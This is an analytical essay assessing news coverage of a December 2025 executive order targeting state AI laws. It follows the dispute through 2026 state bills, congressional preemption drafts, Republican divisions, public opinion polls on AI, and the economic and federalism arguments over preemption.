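The Journal covered the signing in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Curtail State AI Laws* (December 2025). It said the order "aims to override" state laws and would let the Justice Department "punish" states that have them.

"Aims to override" accurately describes the goal, since the order says a national framework must forbid conflicting state laws. The word "aims" matters because the order cannot override anything by itself, as the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump’s Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework”* (2025) explained. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) omitted this qualification, writing that Trump had signed an order "to override state AI laws". Semafor's *Trump signs executive order banning states from regulating AI* (2025) contradicted its own headline two paragraphs later, saying the order could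 not override state laws.

"Punish" is less accurate. The order directs the Justice Department to sue states, and a successful suit would stop a state from enforcing its law without fining or penalizing the state for having passed it. The department also did not need the order to do this, since it had sued states over their laws before, including Arizona in 2010 over immigration. The order's threat to withhold grants could fairly be called punishment, but the Commerce Department and other agencies control those grants. Readers of the Journal's sentence would therefore connect the penalty with the wrong department and might not realize that the main threat to states was financial.

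The day after the signing, Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt accused major news organizations of misleading readers by telling them that Trump could override state law "with a memo". His article, *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025), reproduced headlines from The New York Times, CNN, CNBC, NBC and The Guardian as examples. He praised NPR for reporting that the order was probably illegal, and Barron's, which Dow Jones also publishes, for mentioning the court battles ahead.

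Masnick was right that the order left state laws in force, but he overstated his case in places. The New York Times' *Trump Signs Executive Order to Neuter State A.I. Laws* (2025) opened by saying that the order "aims to neuter" those laws, a qualification much like the Journal's. He also wrote, correctly, that the Justice Department cannot challenge a law merely because it conflicts with the order, but the clause he quoted tells the task force to rely on legal grounds such as interstate commerce. His strongest point was that those grounds could hurt Republican states too. If courts accepted the interstate commerce argument, they might also strike down those states' laws on social media and age verification.

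The Journal was not among the outlets Masnick criticized, and his complaint mostly doesn't apply to its report. "Curtail" is milder than "block" or "ban", although a reader who saw only the headline could still think the order itself limited state laws.

### After the order

The order did not stop states from legislating. Six months later, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, an Associated Press story by Levy (2026), reported that they were "increasingly doing just that". The new bills dealt with chatbots that talk to children, employers' use of AI and the prevention of catastrophes. They were narrower than earlier proposals, such as those to hold developers responsible for biased systems. Levy attributed the change to governors who had vetoed or otherwise derailed broader bills because the bills seemed too hard on the industry. The order may have made the governors more cautious,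 but some already were before Trump signed it.

PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation* reported that technology companies' lobbyists were moving away from trying to block all state regulation. Groups that favored stricter rules had raised enough money, some of it from sources connected to Anthropic, to keep a permanent presence in state capitals.

The legal dispute moved to Colorado, whose AI Act the order names. Addicting Info's October 2026 explainer *Who gets to regulate AI?* called the state "the test case" in the court fight.

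On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, instead of the ten proposed in the 2025 moratorium. The preemption would cover laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Unlike the moratorium, the draft included a federal framework for governing AI. A safety group still said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced systems, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

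Less than a week later, Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that the administration was negotiating a broader deal. Congress would block state AI laws in exchange for passing the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act on unauthorized digital replicas, and federal age verification. The offer addressed the concerns about children and artists that had led Blackburn to abandon the compromise a year earlier. Free-speech groups objected to the offer.

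By December 2026 the main proposals in Congress had moved away from preemption. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) described three bills to regulate the most advanced AI: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a federal regulator that could block dangerous models. None had become law, and none would override stronger state laws.

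## Columns and editorials on the fight over state AI laws

How far an opinion piece represents a newspaper depends on its form. An unsigned editorial gives the editorial board's position, so it is fair to write "the Journal argued." An outside commentary, such as a senator's article, gives only the view of the person who signed it, since editors often print people they disagree with. A news columnist works for the newsroom and gathers facts as a reporter does, but may also draw conclusions that a news report would leave out. Those conclusions are the columnist's own, though the newsroom is responsible for the facts.

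Tim Higgins's *The Political Skirmish Over Trump's AI Order Is Just the Beginning* (December 2025) is the only Journal news column on the dispute that turned up in open searches. The Journal may also have published editorials or outside commentary on the moratorium, the December order or state AI laws, but none turned up.

### "Big Tech won"

In a column published on December 14, three days after Trump signed the order, Higgins judged that "Big Tech won". He named three prominent opponents of the order: Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida; Steve Bannon; and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont. He also recalled that Sacks, the AI czar, had once supported DeSantis, now his opponent in the dispute.

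The verdict is a reasonable account of that week, since large developers had asked for relief from state rules and the president had signed an order meant to provide it. It was less accurate as a forecast because states kept legislating, although the narrower bills that Levy described were some gain for the industry. Higgins's headline also left room for a reversal by calling the fight "just the beginning".

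"Big Tech" was also divided over regulation. Anthropic, for example, had supported SB 53. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, an Associated Press story, that by October 2026 leaders of companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that government regulation could catch up. Trump opposed this because he was concerned that China would gain an advantage. The calls for a slowdown would have confused a reader who had taken the column to mean that technology companies all wanted less regulation and had got it.

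### The Republican split

Higgins was right that the order divided Trump's party. The Republicans who objected had different reasons, and some were easier for the White House to win over than others.

DeSantis made a constitutional argument in a speech quoted in Fox Business' *DeSantis says Florida can regulate AI despite Trump’s executive order*: "First of all, an executive order can't block states." He was right, but he also objected on policy grounds that would have applied to an act of Congress too. Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* reported that he had earlier criticized Congress for wanting to block state rules without a "coherent regulatory scheme" to replace them. He was preparing an AI bill of rights for Florida, with parental controls, privacy protections and limits on using a person's likeness without consent.

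Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, had called for an alternative that would protect children as well as American competitiveness. Bannon told Axios that Sacks was "completely" misleading the president on preemption. Senator Blackburn was less critical and said she would work with Trump on the federal framework the order called for. This was consistent with her *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, written after the moratorium's defeat, which defended the states' right to act *until* Congress passed preemptive laws of its own, such as her Kids Online Safety Act.

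The division continued into 2026. In April the Journal reported that the White House had lobbied against AI bills in at least six Republican-led states. According to lawmakers and lobbyists, a White House office that works with the states had told legislators and governors' offices in Florida and Utah that the bills went against Trump's agenda. The White House also lobbied against bills in Nebraska, Missouri, Tennessee and Louisiana. A White House official told the Journal that these were routine discussions and did not amount to pressure. The economist Michael Strain quoted the report in *Trump Is Correct*, published in National Review.

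The two accounts agree that the conversations took place and differ mainly in how they describe them. The lawmakers had reason to feel pressured, because even a polite call could remind them of the December order's threat to withhold grants.

All six states in the Journal's report had Republican leaders, which also undercuts the administration's argument that preemption was needed to keep "progressive" states from controlling AI's future. Vice President J.D. Vance made that argument, according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025), an essay by the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier. Far more states have enacted AI laws than Democrats control: 40 did so in 2025 alone, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures cited by LexisNexis (2025).

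### Disliking AI and voting on it

Higgins suggested that AI's effect on jobs could dominate the 2028 presidential election. He cited a survey in which almost 70% of chief executives expected AI to weaken the job market. He also reported that AI barely registered in voter polling at the time.

Polls published in the fall of 2026 seem to give a different picture of the country. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults in late September. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reported that 64% held that view, about a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8% wanted AI to develop faster. In November, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys that had recruited respondents by random sampling, and all five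 found more negative views than positive ones. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

These results don't contradict Higgins, because they measure attitudes to AI rather than voters' priorities. People who dislike AI may still name prices or immigration as the country's main problem when they have to choose among issues, as they usually do in polls about priorities. An issue can therefore be unpopular for years without affecting an election.

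The Pew Research Center's long-running survey suggests that most of the dislike of AI recorded in 2026 was already present in 2025, when Higgins wrote that AI barely registered with voters. The share of Americans who said the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited hardly changed, from 50% in 2025 to 52% in 2026. The large increase came earlier, from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023.

In 2026, nearly four in ten adults told Gallup and Bentley University that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% the year before, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. The increase followed two years of improving attitudes, and Gallup found the shift especially pronounced among young adults. Gallup asked about harm while Pew asked about feelings, which may explain why Pew's result stayed flat.

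The gap between the parties also depends on the question. In the Pew survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. A wider split appeared in the AP-NORC poll, where 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. Republicans may be nearly as uneasy about AI as Democrats but more willing to accept its pace, perhaps because Trump had presented AI development as a race with China.

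Neither AP-NORC's results nor Roser's comparison shows how many people would change their vote over AI. Many might not, because voters who are worried about AI but see no difference between the parties have little reason to base their vote on it. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% of adults chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans and 39% trusted neither. Two thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but some of them probably disapprove of him on most subjects.

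The political scientist Matt Levendusky, discussing another of the five surveys in ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*, argued that either party could gain by convincing the public that it had the right approach. Even among people who expected AI to be very good for the country, 43% thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

Some evidence suggests that AI became a more important election issue in 2026. Ortutay and Sanders reported in October that data centers had become prominent in major midterm races. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) found that most Americans opposed building more. Data centers give voters something specific to decide, since a candidate can promise to block one nearby. After the election, Londono wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*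 (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that members of the incoming Congress had shown an appetite for "heavy-handed" AI regulation. That is good evidence of what the winners thought their voters wanted, but weaker evidence of why people voted for them.

The public has come to share the chief executives' pessimism about jobs. Nearly eight in ten adults in the Gallup and Bentley survey expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, and 6% expected it to increase them. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that protecting workers should be a high priority for the government. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. Higgins's suggestion about 2028 is therefore more plausible than when he made it, but it probably depends on how many people have lost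 work by then, not only on how many expect to.

Voters can also worry about AI without supporting state laws. A Fox News poll available by December 2025 found that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to developing AI over staying ahead of countries like China. But they were divided over who should oversee the technology, with 28% choosing the industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. These figures don't prove that the public supports either side of the preemption debate.

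### The arguments over preemption

In National Review, Strain makes the economic case for preemption. He calls AI "the strongest potential tailwind" for long-term prosperity and argues that a patchwork of state laws could slow both its development and its spread through the economy. Laws like Colorado's also cover businesses that use AI, so a company operating in many states might put off adopting a useful tool because it can't tell which rules apply.

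National companies already comply with differing state laws in other areas. Every state, for example, has its own law on notifying people whose personal data has been stolen. But large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, so the patchwork argument is more persuasive for start-ups than for the large developers that have pressed it hardest.

Jipping and Malcolm share this concern about start-ups but don't think it requires overriding state laws that protect children. They cite a Supreme Court decision upholding a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, and argue that a national AI policy need not displace such efforts. They favor a national standard but think the administration's version covers too much.

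R Street Institute's *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness* makes a second argument for preemption, objecting that California and New York want to regulate frontier models beyond their own borders. A developer usually builds one model for the whole country, so a California rule about how it is built affects users in Texas, who have no vote in California. This is a serious objection to strict state rules on developing models, but a weaker one to a disclosure law like SB 53, because a Texan loses little when a company discloses more.

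The same article warns that four progressive states were considering more than 240 AI bills, about a quarter of those pending nationwide. That number exaggerates the burden, since legislatures reject most of the bills they consider. About three quarters of the pending bills were in other states, which fits poorly with the article's emphasis on blue states.

Blackburn replies that states are supposed to go first because they can respond quickly to a new problem, and Congress can later choose the best of their approaches as a national standard. She noted that 37 state attorneys general, as well as the 17 Republican governors, had spoken out against the moratorium before the Senate vote. But if Congress never chooses a standard, companies will keep facing the patchwork of state laws they complain about. Preemption has the opposite problem, because banning state laws without setting federal rules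 leaves people unprotected until Congress acts, which was DeSantis's complaint about Congress.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Many critics would accept preemption as part of a federal law they considered strong enough, but the administration has tried to limit state laws before such a law exists. Londono thought the new Congress might produce a compromise, because any strict bill would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.

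In November 2026 the National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, proposed a federal framework for national risks, with states protecting consumers, workers and children (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘Humans must stay in control’*). This would answer R Street's objection about frontier models and preserve the child-safety laws that Jipping and Malcolm defend. But the two kinds of law overlap, because a state rule on what a chatbot may say to a child can also force a developer to change a model that the whole country uses.
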